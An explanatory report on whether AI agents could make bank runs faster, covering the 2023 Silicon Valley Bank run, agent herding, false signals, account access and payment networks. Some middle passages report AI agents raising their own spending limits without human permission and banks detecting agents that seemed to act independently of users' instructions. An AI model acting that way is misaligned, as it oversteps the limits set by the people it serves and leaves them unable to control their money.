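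It is less clear that a prompt loan would have rescued Silicon Valley Bank. PacWest, another Californian bank with venture capital customers, announced in early May 2023 that its cash and available liquidity came to 188 percent of its uninsured deposits. It still lost 9.5 percent of its deposits that week. Kelly and Rose take this as a sign that customers will leave a bank they think has no future, even if it can pay them. A loan on 9 March might at least have given Silicon Valley Bank time to find a buyer.

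Most of the other banks that had runs survived by borrowing. Cipriani and colleagues found that nearly all of these survivors borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders. Some also used the discount window, where the heaviest users borrowed the equivalent of a third of their assets. The surviving banks did not noticeably reduce their securities holdings, so there was no wave of fire sales. The researchers recommend that banks place enough collateral at the window in advance, which some reformers want to make compulsory.

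The Federal Reserve's (2023) review, led by Barr and published on 28 April, blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks. It also concluded that the Federal Reserve's supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did find. The review stops at 8 March, the day before the run, so it explains how the bank became fragile but does little to explain why the money left so fast.

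### The guarantee of 12 March

When regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, the FDIC announced that uninsured depositors would not get all their money back immediately. Customers of other banks reacted within hours. At the banks that had runs that day, about 90 percent of the money withdrawn left after noon Eastern time, just after news of the closure broke. That share was 28 percentage points higher than on other days.

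The law normally requires the FDIC to handle a failed bank in the cheapest way, which can leave uninsured depositors with losses. An exception lets it protect them if the whole financial system is at risk. At 6:15 p.m. on Sunday 12 March, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced they were using this exception to guarantee every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. The FDIC estimates that it absorbed $16.7bn of losses that uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026).

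The Federal Reserve also opened the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent against the face value of government bonds. A bank could borrow $100 against a $100 bond that would sell for $76. By Wednesday banks had borrowed only $12bn from the program, compared with $153bn from the discount window, so any help it gave in the first days came mostly from raising confidence in banks.

The guarantee did not stop the runs immediately. Nineteen banks had runs on Monday, several for the second time. Cipriani and colleagues checked whether the money was leaving on orders that customers had placed over the weekend, before the announcement. Such withdrawals should have gone out early in the morning, but the money left throughout the day.

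One likely reason is that the guarantee covered only the two failed banks. Depositors at First Republic had to guess whether the government would guarantee their money too. Yet even at Silicon Valley Bank's successor, where every dollar was guaranteed, customers withdrew more than they deposited until the end of the week. A company may move even guaranteed deposits because it needs a bank that will process next month's payroll.

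The extreme outflows lasted two days and ended on Tuesday 14 March, according to Liberty Street Economics (2024). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded that the FDIC's actions had likely helped to prevent further instability. The timing supports that, but the guarantee and the emergency lending came at the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. First Republic survived until 1 May with help from a $30bn deposit by eleven large banks, then failed after a second run.

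### Where AI agents could have made a difference

The passages of Barr's Milan speech that reporters quoted, including his two sentences on deposits, don't mention March 2023, but it is hard not to compare his warning with that run. In 2023, people decided to withdraw and electronic payment systems moved the money. Since a wire already took only minutes, depositors spent most of the time between Wednesday's announcement and Thursday's withdrawals reading the news, calling other people and deciding what to do. An agent with a standing instruction could shorten that time.

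Banks also still hold many uninsured deposits, the kind most likely to leave in a run. The uninsured share of American deposits fell to 40.7 percent in mid-2024 and has risen gradually since, mostly at the largest banks, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Banking Analytics*. An AI agent could repeat the runs of 2023 only if it had authority over these deposits, which belong largely to companies.

An AI agent moving deposits would need an account to send the money to. On the first Friday of the runs, the affected banks' payments to the very largest banks rose more than sixfold. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that the customers who left that day were mostly institutions that already had accounts at those largest banks. Anyone else had to open an account first, and an agent would face the same delay unless its owner had already opened one.

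## How would AI agents make a run faster?

Before a depositor's money leaves a bank, somebody has to notice a sign of trouble, decide to act on it and give an order. Then a payment system moves the money, a step called settlement. An agent could cut those first steps from hours to seconds but would do little to speed up settlement. The effect on the bank depends on how many agents react to the same sign and how much money they control.

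### From the news to the transfer

Few people read their bank's press releases, and tweets about Silicon Valley Bank jumped only on the morning after its announcement. Todd Phillips, who teaches at Georgia State University's business school, imagines agents connected to real-time data feeds like those high-frequency traders use. Such an agent would have received the announcement within seconds. It could also monitor documents that few customers open, such as a bank's quarterly accounts.

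An agent that reads more about a bank will not necessarily judge its safety better. An agent that tracked Silicon Valley Bank's published bond losses might have moved its owner's money in late 2022, when the bank still had time to replace the deposit. But an agent that withdrew money because of such losses would also have withdrawn it from many banks that were in no immediate danger.

Deciding whether to withdraw was probably the slowest step for depositors in March 2023. *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack*, an article by the payments news site PYMNTS, points out that a person may pause, call the bank or wait for confirmation, whereas an agent may carry out its instructions immediately. The bank can use that pause to reply. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, a Stanford working paper, simulates depositors who see a viral panic post and tests messages the bank could send them. If agents act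 on the post within seconds, the money will be gone before the bank has written its message. If an agent must ask its owner before moving money, much of the human delay returns, especially at night.

To order a transfer, a household logs in and fills out a form, and a company may need a second employee to approve a large payment. Phillips describes an agent whose language model turns the customer's instruction into code that sends the order to the bank through an API, a link that lets one program use another. This takes seconds if the agent has full authority. If the company still requires a second approval, the agent can prepare the payment but must wait for someone to approve it.

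A customer who has no account elsewhere also needs to open one. Krogstrup and colleagues think identity checks may not prevent an AI tool from opening one for her, once she has uploaded her documents and authorized it to act for her. She could therefore do the slow part when she sets up the agent, months before any trouble.

A wire settles in minutes and an instant payment in seconds, whether a person or an AI agent orders it. An agent might, however, choose the fastest network open at that hour.

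Two other delays would remain, and both would slow small depositors more than large ones. Suppose a bank lets each customer send $10,000 a day through its app. A household with $400,000 would need forty days to empty its account, even with an agent. A million such households could still withdraw $10bn on the first day. Large companies mostly send wires, so the app's limit would not affect them.

The other delay is the time a bank needs to check and release payments. Rajan and Ruaño include a limit on how fast the bank can process withdrawals in their simulation of a run. Suppose the $100bn bank from the first section can release 20 transfers a second. Depositors who stay begin to lose money once $52bn has been withdrawn. The bank would need almost three hours to pay out that amount in transfers of $250,000. If the transfers averaged $11.6 million, as they did on the first day of Signature's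 run, it would need less than four minutes.

Representative Bill Foster told regulators in June 2026 that, with AI agents, Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds rather than hours, Banking Dive reported. That would require the bank to release payments much faster than in this example and every large depositor to act at almost the same moment. The "minutes" timescale in Barr's speech fits the arithmetic better, although it also assumes that a great deal of money moves at about the same time.

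### How separate decisions become one run

Phillips makes the clearest argument that agents would speed up a run. He imagines a repeat of the run on Silicon Valley Bank in which a large share of the uninsured depositors use agents instructed to minimise the risk of loss. The agents read the bank's press release and its accounts, conclude that the bank has become riskier, and move the money. The result is a bank run, even though each agent has considered only its own user's needs, nobody has told the agents to coordinate, and no venture capitalist has had to call anyone.

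He also expects only three or four large language models to be on the market, because they are so expensive to develop. He argues that agents built on the same model will respond identically to the same information and commands, so at least a quarter of all agents will act the same way. If a quarter of a bank's depositors withdraw their money at once, the bank becomes insolvent. Roosevelt Forward's *AI's Risks to the Financial System* (2024) contains an earlier version of his argument and warns of agents "reacting to market conditions in nearly identical ways".

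Shared models make extreme outcomes more likely, even if the average agent is no more likely to withdraw than before. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 10 percent chance of withdrawing after a certain piece of news. If they decide independently, the number who withdraw will almost always be between 900 and 1,100, which the bank can plan for. If they all make the same choice, there is a 90 percent chance that none withdraw and a 10 percent chance that all of them do. The average is 1,000 in both cases, but in the second the bank has to be able to survive all 10,000 withdrawing at once.

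*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026), shows formally that a shared model creates a risk that remains however many agents use it. The paper covers agents doing many kinds of work, and its numbers are illustrative, so it supports the logic of Phillips's argument but does not show how large the effect would be for deposits.

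His numbers are the weaker part. There are already more than four capable models. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) used seven models from six families in its simulations. But the number of models matters less than how many customers each one has. If one popular phone assistant ran on a single model and managed 60 percent of agent-managed deposits, five rival models would do little to protect a bank.

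Phillips's figure is also a quarter of all agents, which equals a quarter of a bank's depositors only if every depositor has an agent. If agents manage 30 percent of deposits and move a quarter of that money, the bank loses 7.5 percent of its deposits. Even losing 25 percent would not make the invented bank insolvent, because its fire-sale loss would be $1.25bn and it has $8bn of equity. A weaker bank might fail, and so might this one if the $25bn outflow frightened the remaining depositors.

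Copies of the same model do not always make the same move. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, found that 30 copies with identical prompts could split when the right choice depended on what the others did. Real agents would differ far more, because they would have different owners.

Four customers of the invented bank could use the same assistant and still react differently. A teacher has $100,000 there, all insured, so a sensible agent leaves it alone. A builder has $2 million but has to pay his workers the next morning, so his agent moves only what he can spare. A retired couple are asleep and have told their agent to ask before moving anything, so their money stays for now. A software company has told its agent to withdraw its money at the first rumour, and its $30 million is gone within a minute. The reactions will be even more spread out if one agent reads a newswire and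 another checks the news once a day.

But these differences are smallest among the customers who matter most in a run. Companies with large uninsured balances stand to lose money if the bank fails, and many would probably give their agents similar instructions. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that explicit guidance to maximise profit could induce AI agents to herd. Default settings could also make agents behave alike. If an app came with "protect my savings" switched on and applied the same test of safety for everybody, millions of customers' agents would follow the same instruction.

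Agents built on different models could still withdraw deposits at the same time if they monitored the same signal. A bank's share price is an obvious candidate because it is public, it changes by the second, and software can compare it with a threshold without interpreting anything. In March 2023, banks with falling share prices tended to have net outflows, particularly on Friday 10 March, according to a Richmond Fed summary. Most banks whose shares fell sharply had no run, so human depositors clearly did not withdraw automatically when the price fell, but an agent with a fixed rule would.

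How quickly the price falls also matters. If some agents withdraw after a fall of 10 percent, others after 20 and others after 30, a slow decline spreads the withdrawals over days, while a drop of 40 percent when the market opens triggers them all at once.

Agents may also react to one another. Suppose $1 is withdrawn for other reasons and prompts agents to withdraw another 50 cents, which prompts another 25 cents, and so on. The total comes to $2. If every $1 prompts another 80 cents instead, the total is $5. Nagaraj and Lee call this amplification a social multiplier. They find that if agents defer to one another more under stress, their behaviour can become correlated even without a shared piece of news. In a bank run, agents could react to one another only if they could see the withdrawals or signs of them, such as a falling share price or a wave of online posts.

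### False and planted signals

A false rumour can start a run. Foster described to Banking Dive a world in which everyone's agent is told to withdraw their money "if you even hear a rumor that my bank is in trouble". An agent following that instruction would have no reason to check whether the rumour was true, and anybody with a social media account can start a rumour.

Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, would have a reason to plant a false story about a bank. So would a hostile government, or a criminal who wanted to hide fraudulent transfers among thousands of genuine ones. Past runs that began with misinformation seldom destroyed a sound bank, but those banks usually had time to show that the story was false.

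Suppose a fake statement attributed to a regulator appears at 2:00 p.m. and the regulator denies it at 2:20. If agents need ten minutes to move $30bn out of the invented bank, the money is gone by 2:10. If the bank has to sell assets to cover withdrawals beyond its cash, it loses $2.5bn. The false statement would then have weakened the bank, and even an honest account of its condition would give other depositors a reason to worry. The agents might send the money back after the denial, but few people would think to include that in a standing instruction.

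Misleading signals can also arise without anyone planting a story. PYMNTS describes how a run could begin when a wave of account takeovers, false balance information or blocked payments affects a visible group of customers. Company treasury software or AI agents might respond to the resulting risk alerts without waiting for a person to investigate. PYMNTS does not predict that fraud will cause a run, and Silicon Valley Bank's failure had nothing to do with fraud. But an agent may struggle to tell a broken payment system from a failing bank. If a bank took its systems offline for maintenance at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, an agent could fail to log in and treat that as a sign that the bank was in trouble.

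An update to the agents' software could have a similar effect without any news. If the new version applied a stricter safety test, a bank that passed on Monday could fail the test on Tuesday, even though nothing about the bank had changed.

PYMNTS distinguishes a hijacked bot from an authorised agent that acts on flawed information. A bank trying to stop the outflow can refuse an order if it finds that a criminal has taken over the agent. But if a customer's own agent has acted on a false story, the order is still valid and the customer is entitled to her money.

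### How long the invented bank would last

Suppose that customers of the invented bank who manage their own accounts, rather than using AI agents, withdraw $4bn an hour, roughly the pace of Silicon Valley Bank's run. The bank's $20bn of cash lasts five hours, and withdrawals reach the $52bn threshold after thirteen hours.

Now suppose that agents manage some of the deposits and move all of them within ten minutes, while people keep withdrawing $4bn an hour. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured what share of deposits agents manage or how quickly those deposits would leave in a run.

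| Share of deposits that agents move | Cash runs out after | Withdrawals reach $52bn after |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 hours | 13 hours |
| 10% | 2.5 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 30% | 6.5 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| 50% | 4 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 60% | 3.3 minutes | 8.6 minutes |

If the agents' share is 30 percent, the bank runs out of cash in under seven minutes and then has to borrow or sell assets. After the agents have withdrawn $30bn, the bank still has five and a half hours before withdrawals reach $52bn, because people take that long to withdraw the remaining $22bn. If the share is 50 percent, people need to withdraw only $2bn more, which takes them half an hour.

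The time it takes withdrawals to reach $52bn depends more on how much money agents move than on how fast they move it. If the agents with 30 percent of deposits took an hour instead of ten minutes, the cash would last about 35 minutes, but withdrawals would still reach $52bn after five and a half hours. If agents move A billion dollars, withdrawals reach $52bn after (52 − A) / 4 hours however long the agents take, provided that A is below 52 and the agents finish before then. Raising their share from 30 to 50 percent brings the threshold forward by five hours.

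The agents' speed matters again once they control more than $52bn, because they can then push the bank past the threshold on their own. If agents had a 60 percent share, slowing them from ten minutes to an hour would give the bank about 49 minutes instead of less than nine.

The share in the table includes only money that moves. If agents manage half of all deposits but only half of that money leaves, the share is 25 percent, and withdrawals reach $52bn after 6.75 hours instead of 30 minutes. Differences between agents' owners can therefore give the bank several more hours.

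The human pace of $4bn an hour is also uncertain. If it fell in proportion to the deposits that people still managed themselves, withdrawals would reach the threshold after almost eight hours if agents managed 30 percent of deposits, and after one hour if they managed 50 percent. But people might just as well speed up, because learning that the bank had lost $30bn in ten minutes would give them more reason to leave.

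### When agents only want a better rate

Agents could also set off a run while looking for higher interest. Phillips imagines a customer who tells her agent to maximise the interest on her bank account, and Apple offering iPhone users the same service through Siri for a small fee. This switching would not be a run at first, but it would draw out insured money, which usually stays in the bank during a panic.

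Suppose agents move $15bn out of the invented bank over three months for this reason. The bank pays them from its cash, which falls from $20bn to $5bn. It has lost nothing on its loans and still has its $8bn of equity. But its next quarterly accounts show that three-quarters of the cash has gone. If people then withdraw $4bn an hour, the remaining cash will last 75 minutes instead of five hours, and those who stay will begin to lose money after a little over nine hours instead of thirteen.

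The bank could try to keep its deposits by matching the higher rate. Paying four percentage points more on $100bn would cost it $4bn a year, half its equity. It could instead sell bonds to rebuild its cash, but it would have to report a loss if they had fallen in value. An agent watching for signs of weakness could treat either choice as one. Silicon Valley Bank's bond sale alarmed its depositors, although its deposits had been shrinking before then mainly because customers were spending their money, not because they were looking for better rates.

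A bank that loses deposits over three months at least has time to borrow or find new customers. If agents all responded to the same offer on the same day, the $15bn could leave in an afternoon. The other depositors would hear that $15bn had gone, but could not easily find out that customers had moved it only to earn more interest.

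## Can AI agents move bank deposits today?

By December 2026, most AI assistants that Americans could connect to a bank account could read the balance but not move money. A few agents could pay shops or trade shares. Company treasury departments already had software that could send large sums to other banks.

### What consumer agents can do

The agent that drew the most attention was Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, reported that Meta was offering it only to adults in the United States. Muse soon overtook ChatGPT as the country's top free app. Shares in JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo fell more than 3 percent within days, as investors worried that Muse would help people find cheaper financial services, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents*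 (2026).

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, Muse runs on its own computer in the cloud, where it can open a browser, fill out forms and keep working after the user closes the app. It buys things with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which creates a card number that works only once. Users can also connect their accounts through Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to apps. Hong (2026) reported in *'You don't want rogue agents'* that Muse can then read their balances, transactions and investments.

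Neither function moves savings from one bank to another, because the card number is for paying merchants and the Plaid connection only shares information. But Muse can also use passwords that its owner types into the browser, so it might be able to fill in a bank's transfer form as it would any other form. Meta does not list bank transfers among Muse's uses. Whether Muse can make one probably depends on whether the bank lets it log in.

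Muse prompts its user for approval before "sensitive actions", which Meta says include sending an email and making a purchase. A bank transfer would presumably need approval too. A worried customer could give it within seconds during the day, but a transfer at night would have to wait until she woke up.

Other assistants can do less. In November 2026, Anthropic gave paying American subscribers a test version of a personal finance feature for its assistant Claude. The feature can analyse up to two years of transactions but cannot move or invest money through its Plaid connection, according to Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026). The assistant Instinct has the same kind of read-only connection, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026). ChatGPT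 can also connect to financial accounts, and Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet.

Some investment platforms give agents more freedom. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital let customers use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to set up savings plans and place trades. Customers had to approve the trades, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money, Hong writes. The American broker Robinhood lets an agent place orders with money the customer has put in a separate account, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The customer can set a firm spending limit and turn the agent off with one tap. Even a malfunctioning agent could reach only the money in that account.

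Agents also spend stablecoins, digital tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. Charles writes that they have made more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment system from the crypto exchange Coinbase. That figure does not measure how much money they moved, and many of the payments may have been tiny. He also reports that nine out of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on wallets from the stablecoin company Circle without human permission. A bank that allowed agents would therefore have to enforce its limits itself, where the agents could not change them. For now, stablecoin payments affect bank deposits only when a customer uses a deposit to buy the tokens.

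### Ways into a bank account

The simplest way for a customer to give an agent access to her account is to share her username and password. The agent logs in to the bank's website and clicks the same buttons she would. It can do whatever she can do there, including send money.

If the agent also uses the customer's own phone and internet address, its activity looks to the bank like the customer's. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, told an American Banker conference that he had built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that Truist's systems would distinguish their activity from his own. An agent in the cloud, such as Muse, is probably easier to spot, because it logs in from a data centre instead of the customer's home. A bank may also notice when an agent fills out a form faster than a person can type. If the bank texts a security code to the customer's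 phone, she has to give the agent the code or let it read her messages.

A customer can share her bank data with an agent through a company such as Plaid without giving the agent her password. Typically she logs in with her bank and chooses what to share, and the bank lets the data company fetch that information. The bank knows which company is requesting the data and can block its access. Sierra, which makes customer service agents for businesses, has built an agent that asks for this permission during a conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026).

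An agent with read-only access to an account cannot send money from it, but another bank can still collect money from it. When a customer opens a savings account elsewhere, the new bank often offers to collect the first deposit from her old account by direct debit, once she supplies the account number and authorises the debit. If the new bank allows agents, her agent could request the debit there without logging in to the old bank, which would receive an ordinary request from another bank. The debit usually takes at least a day, so an agent could use it to get around a ban on agents at the old bank, but not to empty an account in minutes.

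Banks can also offer a channel made for software. Company treasury systems have long connected directly to banks. Ward described how banks give these systems limited authority to move money and log what they do. The bank knows which system is sending an order and can refuse any order that exceeds that system's limits. Ward expects consumer agents to need similar permissions. Some smaller American banks are already giving agents access to accounts, Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*.

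Finally, a bank can provide the automation itself. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, a sweep service that automatically moves idle money to where it can earn more. If a bank looks weak, its own sweep is unlikely to move customers' money to a competitor.

### The agents that banks could not identify

Speaking in Milan about agents attempting to act in retail customers' accounts, Barr said the banks could not verify "authenticity, consent, and alignment with customer instructions", as Charles quotes him. To verify authenticity, a bank has to establish whose agent it is, since a criminal's program could pose as a customer's assistant. It also has to know what the customer has consented to, because she may have let an assistant look at her account without agreeing to any transfers.

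It is harder for a bank to check whether an agent is following its customer's instructions. A genuine assistant with full permission might still misunderstand the customer and withdraw her savings because of a rumour she would have ignored. Better login checks would not help, because the login is valid and only the customer knows what she meant. The bank could ask her to confirm each transfer, but in a run it would have to ask thousands of customers at once.

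Barr gave no count and named no bank. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had given more detail on the news site Axios on 22 October, relying mostly on unnamed sources. She wrote there and in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that customers had generally given the agents their logins, which most banks' rules forbid. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's activity.

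The evidence for these reports is thin. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Barr's statement three and a half weeks later makes the reports somewhat more credible, because a Federal Reserve governor can ask banks directly. But in the passages reporters quoted, he did not explain how he knew, and he may have been referring to the same cases. Neither he nor Mills described an agent moving a customer's deposit to another bank.

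### What large banks stopped in October 2026

On 13 October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the ban covers moving money and paying bills. The next day Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits and wanted a person to approve money leaving an account. Citigroup said it did not allow outside agents to log in to customer accounts or make transactions there, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026).

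The broker and bank Charles Schwab took a similar position the same week, PYMNTS reports. By 22 October Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking outside agents. Mills names Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, but does not report a ban there.

Customers can still share account information. Citigroup allows certain data companies read-only access, and JPMorgan supports data sharing that customers have authorised. A JPMorgan customer can therefore ask an assistant how much she has on deposit and whether it exceeds the deposit insurance limit.

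The banks can enforce these rules only against agents they detect. A JPMorgan spokesperson told Hong that the bank refuses access when it detects an outside agent trying to log in with a customer's details. It also blocks some services that customers use to share those details, according to EconoTimes. Bank of America has warned customers not to give their passwords to AI assistants.

Schwab blocks Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS, which is very few for a company with tens of millions of accounts. Few customers may have tried to use Muse there, or Schwab may catch only some of the attempts. We can't tell from the number of blocked logins, because it excludes agents that Schwab mistook for customers.

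Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion of deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3 percent on that money would cost them $47bn a year, close to half their combined earnings, according to figures Albu cites from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. An agent looking for a better rate would threaten those earnings even if it never made a mistake. Albu writes that regulators have nonetheless privately welcomed the restrictions.

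The restrictions could be temporary. JPMorgan says it will block outside agents until it has built tools to protect customers, and Bank of America is still deciding who should pay when an agent makes a mistake. Several executives told Mills that customers would want to use agents and that banks would need to compromise. Until then, people who want an agent to manage their money have a reason to choose the smaller banks that allow it. If many do, agent-managed deposits will collect at banks that may find it harder to replace them quickly.

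### How fast the payment networks are

An agent that gets into an account has to use the same payment networks as everyone else. The table shows the main American ones.

| Network | When it settles payments | Usual time | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACH | business days | one or two business days | just under $100m |
| Same-day ACH | business days, three times a day | a few hours | $1m |
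| Fedwire | 9 p.m. to 7 p.m. Eastern time, from Sunday evening to Friday evening | seconds after the bank sends it | just under $10bn |
| RTP | at any hour | seconds | $10m |
| FedNow | at any hour | seconds | $10m |

The Automated Clearing House (ACH) is slower because it settles payments in batches. Fedwire handles each wire separately, so most of the delay occurs while the bank checks the order before sending it. Many banks stop accepting customers' wires an hour or more before Fedwire closes.

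Instant payment systems have become much more useful to large depositors since March 2023. When customers ran on Silicon Valley Bank that month, FedNow had not yet opened, and RTP had a limit of $1 million per payment. The Clearing House, the bank-owned company that runs RTP, raised that limit to $10 million in February 2025. The Federal Reserve raised FedNow's limit to the same amount that November.

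This matters most at weekends. Fedwire is closed for 50 hours from Friday evening to Sunday evening, so a company that hears bad news about its bank on a Saturday can move money only through an instant system. Many banks use these systems only to receive payments, so the company may not be able to send one. RTP also requires the sending bank to set money aside beforehand and limits its payments to that balance. A run could therefore start on a Saturday, but it might soon use up the money available for instant payments.

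The amounts in the table are network limits, and banks usually set much lower ones for households. Zelle, a payment service that many banks build into their apps, often has a limit of a few thousand dollars a day. Even if every customer could send $10,000 a day, it would take 5.2 million customers to withdraw $52bn from the invented $100bn bank, and it may not have that many. Companies that could send the full $10 million at a time would need only 5,200 payments, or fewer than nine a second in a ten-minute run.

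A bank may also delay a customer's first payment to a new recipient, or cap it at a smaller amount, because criminals usually send stolen money to an account the victim has never paid before. An agent moving its owner's savings to a new bank would look much like this kind of theft.

### The checks on a new account

An American bank has to collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, such as a Social Security number, and verify her identity. An online bank can often do this in minutes if her details match existing records. If they don't, she may have to send a photo of an identity document and wait for an employee to review it.

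She then has to connect the old account to the new one. Some banks do this by sending two deposits of a few cents and asking her to report the amounts, which takes a day or two. Others can verify the account immediately through a company such as Plaid. At best, an agent might open a household account and order the first transfer within an hour, provided its owner is there to confirm her identity.

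Opening an account takes longer for a company because the bank typically checks that the business exists, who owns and controls it, and which employees may send money, and somebody has to provide the documents. An agent cannot do much to speed up a review by the bank's staff. In a run, a company's agent would move money quickly only if the company already had an account at a second bank, as many of the institutions that left first in March 2023 apparently did.

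### Which deposits could leave within minutes

Company deposits are the most exposed. Suppose a software company has $30 million at the invented bank and an account at another bank. It has connected an AI agent to its treasury system, which can send wires of up to $30 million without a second approval. On a weekday afternoon, the agent could send all $30 million in one wire, and the money could arrive within minutes. On a Saturday, it would have to send three instant payments of $10 million each, and both banks would have to allow payments of that size.

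Existing treasury systems often follow fixed rules, such as moving any balance above $1 million into an investment fund every evening. To use an AI agent instead, a company would have to let a model decide when and where to send money. It is unclear how many companies have done this, and a careful finance director would probably insist on a second approval. But treasury systems are already connected to the bank, and the October restrictions would not necessarily affect them. The banks described the restrictions mainly as a way to stop outside agents from logging in to customer accounts, whereas a treasury system connects with the bank's permission.

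Much less household money could leave a bank within minutes. For example, a woman might have $400,000 in one account at JPMorgan, of which $150,000 is uninsured. An AI assistant with a Plaid connection could identify the uninsured portion but not move it. If she gave the assistant her password and JPMorgan didn't notice, a daily limit on app transfers could still spread the withdrawal over many days. A wire could be faster, but banks often limit consumer wires too, or ask for extra confirmation.

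Moving to a smaller bank that allows agents would make it easier for her agent to access her account, but the bank could still limit how much the agent sends each day. Barr's warning was about retail customers, but in December 2026 most of the money that agents could take out of a bank in minutes belonged to companies.

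## Would AI agents run together?

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* on 27 September 2026, seven weeks before Barr spoke in Milan. Muse was climbing the app charts at the time, and Slok argued that it and similar assistants could soon move household cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1 percent on average, to accounts that pay 3.3 to 5 percent. A household that moves $10,000 from an account paying 0.1 percent to one paying 4.5 percent gains $440 a year.

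### Slok and his critics

Slok wrote that if every household used an agent this way, banks could lose "a large share of the cheap deposits" that they use to make loans. The quotation is from *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money*, by the fintech newsletter writer Beliūnas (2026). Slok considered this a problem for the whole financial system, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026). He named SoFi, which was paying 4.5 percent, and LendingClub among the companies that offered better rates.

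Four days later American Banker published Crosman's reply, in which experts called such runs possible but unlikely, citing technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. The technical hurdles grew in October, when the largest banks began blocking outside agents.

Slok and these experts disagree less than one would think from the headlines. They can both be right, because he described what would happen if every household let an agent manage its cash, and they doubted only that an agent would sweep up all consumers' deposits any time soon. The open question is how many customers will hand over their accounts, and when. In *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, a column for the same newspaper, Vigna (2026) thought that Slok might be premature but "not that premature".

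Beliūnas raised a different objection. He expects agents to hurt banks' profits long before they threaten deposits, and he points out that most of the cash would stay in the banking system. If he is right, the term "bank run" doesn't fit what Slok described.

### How switching differs from a run

Slok described customers switching banks for a better rate. Such a customer gains the same $440 whether or not anyone else moves. If many others leave, her bank may raise its rate to keep its remaining customers, which gives her less reason to go. Switching therefore tends to slow itself down, unlike a run, in which withdrawals prompt more withdrawals.

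When a customer moves $10,000 from JPMorgan to SoFi, the deposit moves from one bank to another. JPMorgan pays SoFi's bank from its account at the Federal Reserve, and SoFi then owes the customer $10,000. Slok's two examples are often called fintech companies, but both own insured banks, so deposits that move to them stay in the banking system.

Some money would leave bank deposits for investment products. JPMorgan's Smart Cash, for example, is meant to move idle money into higher-yielding brokerage products, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). But a fund that receives the cash usually buys securities, and the seller usually puts the proceeds in a bank. The banking system as a whole therefore loses little money, though the money may end up at a different bank.

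This weakens Slok's claim about the whole financial system. A bank that loses cheap deposits may lend less or charge borrowers more, but the bank that receives the money has more to lend. Banks' total deposit costs would still rise, because the money would earn 4 percent at the new bank instead of nothing.

### Who pays for the higher rate

The money most obviously at stake is the $1.6 trillion that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold in accounts paying no interest. Not all of it would move, because customers need some of it for next week's bills and companies often leave balances in such accounts in return for lower bank fees. But the three banks earn a great deal from the rest, because they pay almost nothing for it and can earn interest by lending it out or keeping it at the Federal Reserve.

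Suppose $30bn of the invented bank's $100bn of deposits pays no interest, and agents are about to move $10bn of it to accounts that pay 4 percent. The bank could pay 4 percent on all $30bn, which would cost $1.2bn a year. Or it could let the $10bn leave and borrow the same amount elsewhere at 4.5 percent, which would cost $450 million a year. Matching the rate becomes cheaper only when agents are ready to move more than about $27bn of the $30bn.

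Most banks take a third approach, offering a decent rate in a separate savings account or a time-limited promotion and paying everyone else no interest. This works only while most customers don't ask for the better rate. An agent that checks rates every morning would ask on behalf of all its users, and the bank would lose the income it earns from people who never look.

Investors seem to have taken the idea seriously. Beliūnas reports that the "consumer inertia basket" that Goldman Sachs tracks lost more than 7 percent in six trading days in September. Charles Schwab's shares fell 6.1 percent. These falls reflect investors' fears about profits. They are not evidence that customers had begun to move their money, and they don't indicate whether a run is likely.

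### When switching becomes dangerous

Even when the deposits go to another bank, the bank that loses them has less cash left to meet withdrawals in a later panic, as the invented bank did after agents moved $15bn.

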